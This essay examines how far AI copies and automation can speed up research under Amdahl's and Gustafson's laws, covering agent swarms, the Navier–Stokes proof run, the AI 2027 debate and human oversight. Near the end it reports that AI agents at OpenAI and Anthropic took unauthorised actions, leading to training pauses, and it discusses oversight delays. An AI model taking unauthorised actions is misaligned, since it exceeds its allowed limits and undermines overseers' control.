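Amdahl's law gives the shortest time for a job of fixed size. Gustafson instead fixed the time and calculated how much more work a bigger machine could do in it. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, which had a computer with 1,024 processors. Three of its programs, which simulated beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, had serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% on a single processor. By Amdahl's formula, the full machine could run jobs of fixed size with those serial shares only 112 to 201 times as fast. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 when the jobs grew with the machine.

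The programs reached those speedups on bigger problems. Finer detail makes the parallel part of a calculation grow, while serial parts such as loading the program hardly do. Gustafson's law, which he credited to his colleague E. Barsis, is

S = s′ + (1 − s′)N = N + (1 − N)s′

- *S* is how many times as long one processor would need for the enlarged job.
- *N* is the number of processors.
- *s′* is the fraction of the parallel run's time that goes on serial work.

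If the parallel run takes one unit of time, one processor would need the same s′ for the serial work, but N times as long for the rest. Adding the two times gives the formula for S, which has no upper limit as N grows.

The team that kept its old 100-day schedule spent 20 of those days on human steps. If a thousand AI copies worked during the other 80 days, S would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 1,000, or about 800, but the result would still take 100 days.

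This is consistent with Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson measured the serial share against the running time on many processors. The human steps take up 20% of the team's 100 days, but only 0.025% of the 80,020 days the enlarged project would take without the extra copies. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 800.

Gustafson's result depends on the serial part staying the same size, whereas Liang argued that human work usually grows in proportion to the task. A reader's comment under a post by Wadler (2013), *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful*, works out a case in between, in which the serial part grows with the square root of the work. For a project with a human share of 20%, and with unlimited AI labour, the three assumptions give very different limits:

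| How the human work grows | Most work possible in the original 100 days |
|---|---|
| Not at all | No limit |
| With the square root of the project's size | 25 times the original |
| In proportion to the project's size | 5 times the original |

More work also doesn't always produce a proportionally bigger result. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) points out that in many scientific calculations, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. Doubling the detail of a weather simulation in all three dimensions, and halving its time steps to match, takes 16 times as much calculation. A thousand times as much calculation would make the simulation less than six times as detailed in each dimension.

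### When more attempts help

Extra copies help most when each success adds value beyond the others. If a thousand copies each help a different family appeal against a refused benefit, a thousand families gain, although each still waits just as long for its hearing. Throughput rises with the number of copies as long as there are new people to work with and the results remain useful. App developers may already have reached the point where extra results are less useful, since the number of new apps has risen but their total use hasn't.

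Often only one of many attempts needs to succeed. Suppose an AI is looking for one investor. Legal checks take at least 30 days, and a random delay adds an average of 300 more. The random delay follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of reaching an agreement on any given day stays the same however long the talks have lasted. With ten independent attempts, an agreement is ten times as likely on any given day, and the average random delay before the first one falls to 30 days. With n attempts, the expected time to the first success is 30 + 300/n days.

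| Independent attempts | Expected days to first success | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 1 |
| 10 | 60 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 33 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 30.3 | 10.9 |

Parallel attempts remove the delay caused by bad luck but not the minimum time, so the speedup can't exceed 330/30 = 11. If bad luck causes most of the usual delay, this is still a large gain, and the AI doesn't have to work any faster to get it.

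The attempts have to be independent, though. If half of the average delay came from something that affects every attempt, such as nervous investors, 100 attempts would still take about 182 days on average. Copies of one AI may also fail together because they think alike. If 100 attempts at a problem each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% if they are independent, but only 1% if they all succeed or fail together.

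In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls the similarity between AI copies a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to change than brains. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) also expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another, rather than from a single very intelligent agent.

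If all the copies need the same person or office, more attempts mean a longer queue. An office that handles 5 requests a day needs 200 days to get through 1,000, and the average request waits about 100 days. A hundred similar offices sharing the requests would finish in two days. An AI can probably find a hundred investors, but not a hundred national drug regulators. It could, however, compare its thousand proposals first and send only the best five, which would all get an answer on the first day.

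### Preparing for an answer before it comes

While a person decides, AI copies can prepare for each answer the person might give. Computer chips do something similar when they predict which way a program will branch and start calculating before the branch is determined.

Suppose the human steps in the 100-day project are 20 yes-or-no decisions that take a day each. If AI does the rest of the work ten times as fast as people did, it needs 0.4 days before each decision, and the project takes 28 days. But while a person considers one decision, two copies of the AI could prepare the next, one assuming a yes and the other a no. The project would then take 20.4 days, which is 4.9 times as fast as the original instead of 3.6, but the copies would do 15.6 days of work instead of 8 and throw away almost half of it.

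Preparing in advance lets the AI work while the person is thinking, so it can bring a project very close to its ceiling but not past it. If the AI were already 1,000 times as fast, this would save less than two hours.

Preparing for every answer in advance also works only when there are few possible answers. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no decisions takes 1,024 versions, and covering 20 decisions takes over a million. An open question can have an answer that nobody has thought of, as when a committee sends a plan back with an unexpected change, so the decisions that Liang calls novel are the hardest to prepare for. The unused versions also have to be cheap enough to throw away. An AI copy can draft four contracts and delete three, but building four bridges to use one would be too expensive for a company.

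Guessing an answer could raise the ceiling itself if it let several people decide at the same time. Suppose the project's 20 human days are spent on two committee reviews, one after the other, of 10 days each. If an AI could predict with some confidence that the first committee would approve the plan, the second might agree to start at the same time. The human steps would then take 10 days, raising the ceiling from 5 to 10. If the first committee changed the plan at the end, the second would have to start again, and the human steps would take 20 days. If that happened one time in ten, they would take 11 days on average. But the second committee, not the AI, would have to decide whether to work on a plan that might change.

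### Limits among the copies

If a thousand copies work on one project instead of on separate ventures, they have to divide the work and combine their results, which also takes time. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of the System/360 operating system, described this problem among programmers in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law, though he admitted that it was an oversimplification.

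One reason Brooks gave is that newcomers have to learn about the project, and the people who teach them can't do their own work meanwhile. Another is that some tasks can't be divided, just as a pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are available. The number of pairs of people who might need to talk also grows much faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for a team of ten, 4,950 for a hundred and about 50 million for 10,000.

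AI copies avoid some of this. As Trammell notes, a new copy can start with the same training and information as the others, so nobody has to teach it. Copies can also easily share code and records of experiments. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together once they are AIs, but he doubts the number could ever be unlimited.

Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI, and his paper adds this limit to the usual models of technological progress. Those models allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the speed of progress. But they also imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

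In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer: the researchers themselves, or what he calls *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. If a laboratory can use at most 1,000 researchers at once and suddenly has a million, it still makes progress at the pace of 1,000. Trammell asks what would then happen if AI took over AI research completely and each improvement provided still more AI researchers. He distinguishes three cases:

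- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, it never holds research back, and the usual models still apply.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, only later and less steeply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

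Nobody knows which case is right, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

Trammell sees coordination and the *serial depth* of experiments as two separate obstacles in AI research. Experiments have serial depth because a training run consists of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, would shorten each run. A company also couldn't try every possible model at once and keep the best one. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be so many possible models that light would need far longer than the age of the universe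 to cross the hardware storing them.

Computer scientists have a theory about which calculations have this kind of depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many helpers could fill in different squares at once. In a hard one, each number depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of reasoning. A hundred easy puzzles might take as much calculation as one hard one, but extra helpers would speed up only the easy ones.

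Liu and colleagues call a problem *inherently serial* if no practical amount of parallel computing can keep the number of successive steps small as the problem grows. They think simulating many moving objects, planning a series of actions and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial. The theory assumes that such problems exist, which is widely believed but unproven. It also describes the hardest versions of each problem, while the versions people meet in practice may have shortcuts. An approximate answer that many processors can find quickly may also be good enough.

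### How much larger teams of agents achieve

The futurist Ramez Naam reviewed experiments with teams of AI agents in an October 2026 post on the Noahpinion blog. He concludes that extra agents help solve many problems sooner, but help much less with solving harder ones. In his reading, the clearest results from larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 10 agents to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10.

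Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much more. According to Naam, an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson has twice as many researchers producing twice as many papers, and Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress by about 2.6 times. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated the same relationship for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He puts λ, the exponent that also appears in Tadepalli's model, between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Economists have found similar values for human teams.

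These assumptions differ little for a doubling but enormously for a thousandfold increase:

| Source | Twice as many researchers | A thousand times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times the pace | about 14,000 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| Ord, higher estimate | 1.6 times | 126 times |
| Ord, lower estimate | 1.4 times | 32 times |

The right-hand column extrapolates each pattern. None of the four has an upper limit, which is what Trammell thinks is wrong with such models.

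Naam also points to OpenAI, where tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But this is weak evidence about how well agents work together, because agents use tokens for many things besides starting experiments, and OpenAI's researchers may have had too few chips to run more experiments.

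Anthropic's results are more directly relevant because they show how extra agents affect the time a task takes, and the cap is about time. According to Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing Anthropic's tests of the model, reports that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. When the agents had only two hours, 100 did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In that test, the extra agents mostly saved time and didn't make a better result possible.

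However, a paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents scored higher on some tests than single agents that had plenty of time and computing power, and a team completed one task that no single agent did. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. AI research often involves such tasks, so Ord's range could be too low for it. Naam himself warns that the experiments are imperfect and that he has less data than he would like.

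### The Navier–Stokes run

The most impressive result from a large group of agents came in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had proved that the equations allow this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions of the problem the prize accepts.

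The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step, and to verify it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, far too few for every pair among 10,000 to have exchanged even one private message, so they evidently managed without most of the conversations that Brooks worried about.

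Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of agent time. If Ord's range applied to this problem, which nobody has tested, a single agent would have needed roughly one to six years to do what the group did in four days. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, told interviewers that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He attributed less than 10% of the success to teamwork and most of the rest to the unreleased model. About 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours.

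The run is therefore weaker evidence against Naam than you might expect from the number of agents. It shows that a very large group of agents can work on one hard problem without interfering with each other too much, but not how much the last 9,000 contributed.

OpenAI's staff also took part. They chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the success with the related problem, gave them that solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used another AI tool to pass the best ideas from each group to the others. All of this happened within the same 88 hours, so these human steps can't have caused much delay.

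Checking the result has taken much longer. The theorem is probably correct, because the Lean version passed its check. But OpenAI also published a 165-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two don't match. In one place, the Lean version assumes more about a function than the written proof does, and proves a weaker result. In another, it proves a different bound with a different argument. So the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is wrong, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

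Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, Lei and Ren (2026), have rewritten the argument for human readers in two papers totaling more than 280 pages. They covered the first half in September in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, where they called OpenAI's work a major advance, and the second half in November in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. The papers are good evidence that experts can follow the written proof, but they don't yet amount to the general acceptance that the Clay Institute requires for its prize. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the institute also requires a solution to have been in print for at least two years. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

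The agents and the Lean translation took 105 hours, or about four and a half days. If experts need two months to understand the proof, doing the AI's part instantly would shorten the whole process by only about 7%. Adding more agents therefore wouldn't help much, and it might lengthen the wait by giving the same few experts more proofs to read. In late October, OpenAI announced three more results. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that one of them, about the equations behind particle physics, had to wait until 10 November for a committee of five physicists. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he doesn't yet fully understand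 the proof.

The five physicists needed only about two weeks because they checked that the Lean code stated the right problem and let the software check the logic, rather than trying to follow the whole argument themselves. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

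## Does the cap disappear when humans are taken out of the loop?

Running more copies of the AI couldn't have shortened the two weeks that five physicists spent checking OpenAI's particle physics result. But if everyone had trusted an AI to do the checking, nobody would have needed the physicists. Handing a human step to AI shrinks the share of the work left to humans, which raises the cap on the speedup.

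### Why the last steps matter most

Suppose people must do 10 days of work in a 100-day project. The human share is 10%, so AI can make the project at most 10 times faster. If people hand nine of those days of work to AI, the human share falls to 1% and the cap rises to 100 times.

| Human days left | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
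| 10 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No human cap |

Handing the first of the ten human days to AI raises the cap from 10 to 11, while handing over the ninth doubles it from 50 to 100. Each saves one day, but that day is a larger share of the time remaining when few days are left. Once AI takes over the last human day, human steps no longer cap the speedup, which then depends on how fast the AI is and on non-human delays, such as growing cells.

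Removing all ten human days less than doubles the overall speedup if the AI is 10 times as fast, but multiplies it by about 100 if the AI is 1,000 times as fast.

Those last steps are also likely to be the hardest to automate, since organisations will probably start with the easy ones. If a company started with a human share of 10% and halved it every year, its maximum speedup would be 320 times after five years, but the human share would never reach zero.

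### The argument over AI 2027

A 2025 debate about the forecast AI 2027 centred on whether AI could take over these last steps. The forecast describes how AI might go from writing code to outperforming people at everything within a few years. Newman, a software engineer, explained its reasoning and criticised it in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025).

The forecast has four main milestones. A *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the whole job of the best human researcher. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at research than the best human researcher, and an *artificial superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without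 AI help or extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone reached | Forecast speedup | Largest human share that allows it | Time to the next milestone without AI | Time at the forecast speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 3.4 years | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 19 years | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 95 years | 5 months |
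| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | – | – |

The last column assumes the speedup stays constant until the next milestone, although it would probably rise before then. Even at a constant speedup, about 117 years of human work would take only 22 months.

Newman objected that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the research. Besides running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. Some of this will be harder to automate than the rest. In his experience, Amdahl's law often becomes a problem even when engineers are only trying to double a system's speed.

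The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments very well but doesn't speed up carrying them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's formula applies to a fixed set of tasks, and it would limit this AI to a twofold speedup. But the AI could change which experiments are done. If it chose ones that taught the researchers five times as much, progress could be five times as fast without anybody working faster.

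Newman thought this worked only where progress is the product of two factors, such as the number of experiments and the value of each. AI research involves many activities, and a gain in one doesn't always make up for a lack of progress in another. For example, if a company can't tell good answers from bad ones on a subjective task, faster progress elsewhere won't do much to improve its models on that task.

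### From 100 times to 3,000 times

Commenting under the post as snewman, Newman put numbers on his objection. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and not much better, or even worse, at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. If they made up an average share, 5% of the work, the limit would be 20 times as fast.

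Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the forecast's superhuman researcher can do those ten activities too. It also works 30 times as fast as people and has 30 times as many copies. Even if it is only as good as people at the ten activities and extra copies don't help, it still finishes them in a thirtieth of the time. They then take 0.01/30 of the original time, so the limit rises from 100 to 3,000.

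The figure of 3,000 assumes that the other 99% of the work takes no time. Thirty times as many workers, each working 30 times as fast, supply 900 times as much labour. If the other 99% could use all of it perfectly, research as a whole would go about 700 times as fast. To reach the forecast's 2,000 while the ten activities go only 30 times as fast, everything else would have to go nearly 6,000 times as fast. Greenblatt expected AI to be running at 100 times human speed by the time research was going 1,000 times as fast, which would raise the ceiling to 10,000.

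A human share of 1%, which caps the speedup at 100, would not change AI 2027's forecast much, because only the last stretch, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, uses a speedup above 100. That stretch would take about 11 months instead of 5, and the whole path about two and a half years instead of just under two. A human share of 10% would cap the speedup at 10 and lengthen the whole path to 12 years, so the forecast would no longer hold.

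Newman answered that even many very fast AIs might be worth little if their work is too poor. If they chose experiments badly, people would still have to choose them. In Greenblatt's view, such AIs would not have reached the superhuman researcher milestone, which requires beating human researchers at every task that would otherwise hold the work back.

Newman accepted this point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He had taken "AI researcher" to mean a person with that job title, but the forecasters used it to cover nearly all the work of making better models. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone.

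People still need time to reach the milestones. An AI that can do every part of the job is harder to build than one that can do most parts, and people have to build it without its help. Newman said he might now raise his estimate of how long this would take. Greenblatt also thought AI 2027's speedups were too high, although he believed people would need somewhat less time between milestones than it assumed. On balance, he expected somewhat slower progress than the forecast, with a substantial chance of much slower progress. Newman found this quite plausible.

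They still disagreed about how uneven AI's abilities would be. Newman expected AI to stay weak at some activities for a long time, while Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected less unevenness. A coding task that takes a person months is often vague, and nobody can easily mark the steps along the way, so it resembles other kinds of long work. An AI that learned to do such tasks might learn the other kinds at about the same time. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would already have to be close to a general AI, and so could be a long way off.

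They also had no agreed list of the work to be automated. Lifland would have treated data collection separately, while Newman suspected that new fields such as health care would each need their own data and experts. One reader pointed to the physical work in data centres, where technicians replace failed chips, lay cables and test the power supply. Without robots to do this work, fully automated software research would still have to wait for people whenever the hardware breaks.

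### How the forecast has fared so far

The main dates in AI 2027 haven't arrived. In its best-known scenario, superintelligence appears in December 2027, and Lifland gave a 20% chance that progress would be at least that fast. The three published forecasts of when a superhuman coder would arrive had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

The early speedups are easier to check. AI 2027 predicted that in 2026, AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and would then speed up research by 1.05 to 1.6 times. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times. So progress at one leading company, at least, is probably about as fast as AI 2027 expected for this stage, or a little faster. But METR's figure includes causes other than AI, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable. Neither is evidence about whether the later jumps to 5 and 25 times will follow.

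Newman suggested watching how many research activities AI speeds up and whether people need to supervise it less. The evidence on these points is weaker, since researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were still closely involved in the work their AI did.

Greenblatt has since given his own numbers in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He expects AI to automate AI research fully in about 2031 and then to make four or five years of progress in a single year. His figure is much lower than AI 2027's speedup of 25, but it covers all AI progress, including the part that normally comes from more computing power. The talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* includes a guess that better software has caused about half of recent progress. If so, four or five years of total progress without more chips would require eight to ten years' worth of software progress. The talk also suggests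 that full automation might make software progress ten times faster.

These estimates assume that AI does all the research, so something other than people must limit the speedup. A tenfold speedup matches a human share of 10% only by coincidence.

### Would AI that automates its own research be able to do everything else?

Greenblatt expects an AI that can do all of AI research to outperform people at any job within about another year. Lifland has a similar view, because managing long projects in many different situations takes skills that should carry over to other fields. An AI that could learn from very little data could also quickly pick up a new field's specialist knowledge.

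In November 2026, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that taking humans out of the loop would remove the cap. He asked whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or of many separate skills that each have to be learned. He bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks that an AI could also discover. If he is right, an AI could become extraordinarily good at mathematics and coding without learning most other jobs much faster, and it would take decades to spread through the world economy. Hanson compares this to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics, which wouldn't get rich because the world doesn't need that many mathematical consultants.

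Hanson also points out that employers' total spending on programmers has not noticeably risen. He would expect a rise if AI had made programmers much more productive. But this is weak evidence, because capable coding agents are recent and many employers change pay and hiring plans only once a year. The task model also predicts a rise only if σ is above one.

His doubt about METR's finding is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's doubled pace could be a one-time jump, or AI companies could be improving more on the measured tasks than on others. METR warned that its index covers work whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt agrees that AI research is unusually easy to check, and gives this as one reason AI will automate it early. AI research is therefore a poor guide to fields where results can't be checked quickly.

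The disagreement affects where the cap disappears. If skills carry over easily between fields, people could hand their steps to AI in most fields soon after AI automates its own research. If Hanson is right, the cap could disappear from AI software research but remain almost unchanged in hospitals, courts and building sites.

### Computing power as the next limit

A laboratory with no human steps still needs chips to test its ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when automated research would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. By better algorithms they mean ones that reach the same ability with less computing power. Written with simpler letters, their condition for continued acceleration is

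a + b × c > 1

- *a* is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements changes when existing algorithms get 1% better, leaving aside any help from more capable AI.
- *b* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms get 1% better.
- *c* is the percentage by which the pace of improvements rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.

If the sum is exactly one, algorithms that are twice as good improve twice as fast, so the growth rate stays constant. As the algorithms get better, the growth rate rises if the sum is above one and falls if it is below one. In industries from farming to computer chips, economists have found that *a* alone is well below one, because new ideas become harder to find.

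Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.8. The sum is 1.3, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips means that cleverer AI can't test its ideas, *c* might fall to 0.4. The sum is then 0.9, and growth gradually slows even though no person holds anything up.

Full automation is therefore not enough to guarantee an intelligence explosion, because good ideas could run out or something else could become scarce. This is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Besides human labour, Cunningham and colleagues list data and chips as inputs that could hold back progress. Chips are needed to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the next model.

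Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close the real system is to the threshold. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, productivity doubles about every eight points, rather than every five at 15%. The estimate depends on uncertain data and a simplified model, and they think the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

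The importance of computing power depends mainly on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu (2025) on the possibility that labour and computing power are strong complements, meaning that σ is low. In the task model, if labour and experiments each account for half of research spending, unlimited AI labour only doubles research output when σ is 0.5, but multiplies it by 16 when σ is 0.8.

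These limits assume that each hour of chip time stays as useful as before, which people who expect fast progress dispute. In the discussion of AI 2027, one commenter argued that perfect coding and much better *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, could make a fixed amount of computing power over 100 times as useful. If so, the limit with σ at 0.5 would rise from 2 to 200.

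The comment's figure is an extrapolation. The median employee at an AI company is probably ten times worse at using computing power than the best one. Two further tenfold improvements beyond the best employee would make an AI 100 times better. But the tenfold gap is a guess, and the comment leaves open whether research taste can improve that much. Some experiments may need a lot of computing power, however well researchers choose them.

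In their interview, Patel told Greenblatt that many people were trying to make AI models reason in 2022, but the method that eventually worked came only after companies had far more chips. He took this to mean that computing power, not intelligence, had held them back. Greenblatt thought both had. He argued that having plenty of chips let researchers get away with bugs and badly chosen settings, so researchers who made fewer mistakes would have needed fewer chips.

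Patel's example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives an idea of how much automated researchers would have to achieve. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's recent Mythos model probably took a little over 1,000 times as much computation to train. To get from GPT-3 to Mythos in a year without more chips, automated researchers would have to find all the software improvements of the past six and a half years, plus enough others to make up for that thousandfold difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match an early model, GPT-2, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, a further thousandfold improvement would take over seven years, so the automated researchers would have to make about 14 years of software progress in one.

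Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says progress could plausibly accelerate on fixed hardware. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds another obstacle, the need to retrain each new model from scratch, but treats none of the possible bottlenecks as decisive. Automated research seems likely to be faster than human research, but nobody has shown that it could be hundreds of times faster on the same chips.

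### Ways to keep people involved without waiting for them

People may keep doing a step even after AI becomes able to do it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *could* automate from research it *has* automated, because regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs. Organisations can also reduce the human share of the work without removing people entirely.

Human reviewers could approve things in batches, which raises throughput but may make latency worse. A committee that considers 40 similar plans at one meeting spends much less time on each. But if the committee meets once a month, a plan that just misses a meeting waits a month for the next.

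Standing authority can shorten a project much more. A director might let an AI spend up to $10,000 at a time without asking, or sign any contract that follows an approved template. The director decides once, before any project needs it. Suppose a 100-day project has 20 human decisions that take a day each, and standing authority covers 18 of them. The time spent on human decisions falls from 20 days to 2, so the most that AI could speed up the project rises from 5 times to 50 times. This works only for decisions the director can describe in advance, so the two that remain are likely to be unusual ones.

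Another option is to let the AI go ahead while people watch and step in if something looks wrong. People are then out of the loop and delay the process only when they intervene. But an AI that works 1,000 times as fast as people could do 1,000 hours' worth of human work in the hour it takes somebody to notice a mistake. Stopping the AI at that point wouldn't undo the emails it had already sent to customers or the payments it had already made to suppliers.

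Checking samples afterwards has a similar weakness, because it finds mistakes only after they have happened. It does tell a company how often its AI makes mistakes, which helps the company decide how much authority to give it. Checking afterwards may be acceptable for software that a company can quickly repair, but it would be a bad way to approve operations on patients.

### Why organisations might remove people, or keep them

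Competition gives organisations a reason to hand over more steps to AI, and that reason gets stronger as AI gets faster. Suppose people do 10% of the work at one company and 1% at another. If AI is 10 times as fast as people, the second company finishes its projects 1.7 times as fast as the first. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the second company finishes them 9 times as fast. A board that at first saw little point in removing its last human approvals might feel a few years later that it has no choice.

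Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in 2025. They worried that competition would lead companies and governments to replace people with AI bit by bit, until people had little influence over either, even if no AI tried to seize power. Each replacement could make sense for the organisation that made it.

The pressure to take people out of the loop is weaker where customers aren't paying for speed. A family choosing a nursing home may prefer the one with more staff. A company that is liable for its AI's mistakes may want a person to check the expensive decisions. If a rule requires every company in an industry to keep people involved, none of them loses customers by doing so.

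In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues for reserving some work for humans. He was speaking to AI researchers, whose work AI is changing early. He expects the political backlash against AI to grow even stronger if they simply accept that AI will do much of their work "instead of setting clear boundaries". He also thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he advises people to build skills that complement AI, such as judgement.

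Narayanan's warning is political and doesn't depend on people being better than AI at the work they keep. If he is right, removing people quickly could bring some human steps back, because angry voters may demand laws that reserve decisions for people. But researchers who draw boundaries on their own would also face the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A voluntary boundary is easiest to keep when it slows work only a little, and the same boundary sacrifices more speed as AI gets faster.

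AI companies slowed their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. These pauses came after AI agents at both companies had taken unauthorised actions.

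The pauses show that companies in close competition can still stop the fast part of a process and wait for people. But the pauses were limited, because OpenAI's other research soon took up most of the computing power freed by its restrictions on Astra.

The faster AI makes research, the more progress is also lost in a pause. At twice the normal pace, a company that pauses for two weeks loses four weeks of ordinary progress. At AI 2027's speedup of 25, it would lose nearly a year. A company that paused alone would fall that far behind a rival that kept going, but if all the companies paused together, their relative positions would stay the same.

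### When a person's own consent is the goal

Neither better AI nor a change in the rules can replace people in steps where the whole point is that a particular person agrees.

If a woman is deciding whether to give one of her kidneys to a stranger, an AI could find the patient who would benefit most, plan the operation and explain the risks to her. But the hospital would still need her permission, however well the AI could predict her answer.

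She could hand over some parts of the decision, such as by asking her brother to choose the date or letting the hospital pick any patient on its list. But she has to give that authority herself, understand what it covers, and be free to take it back. A general agreement signed years earlier would be a poor substitute if her health or wishes had changed since.

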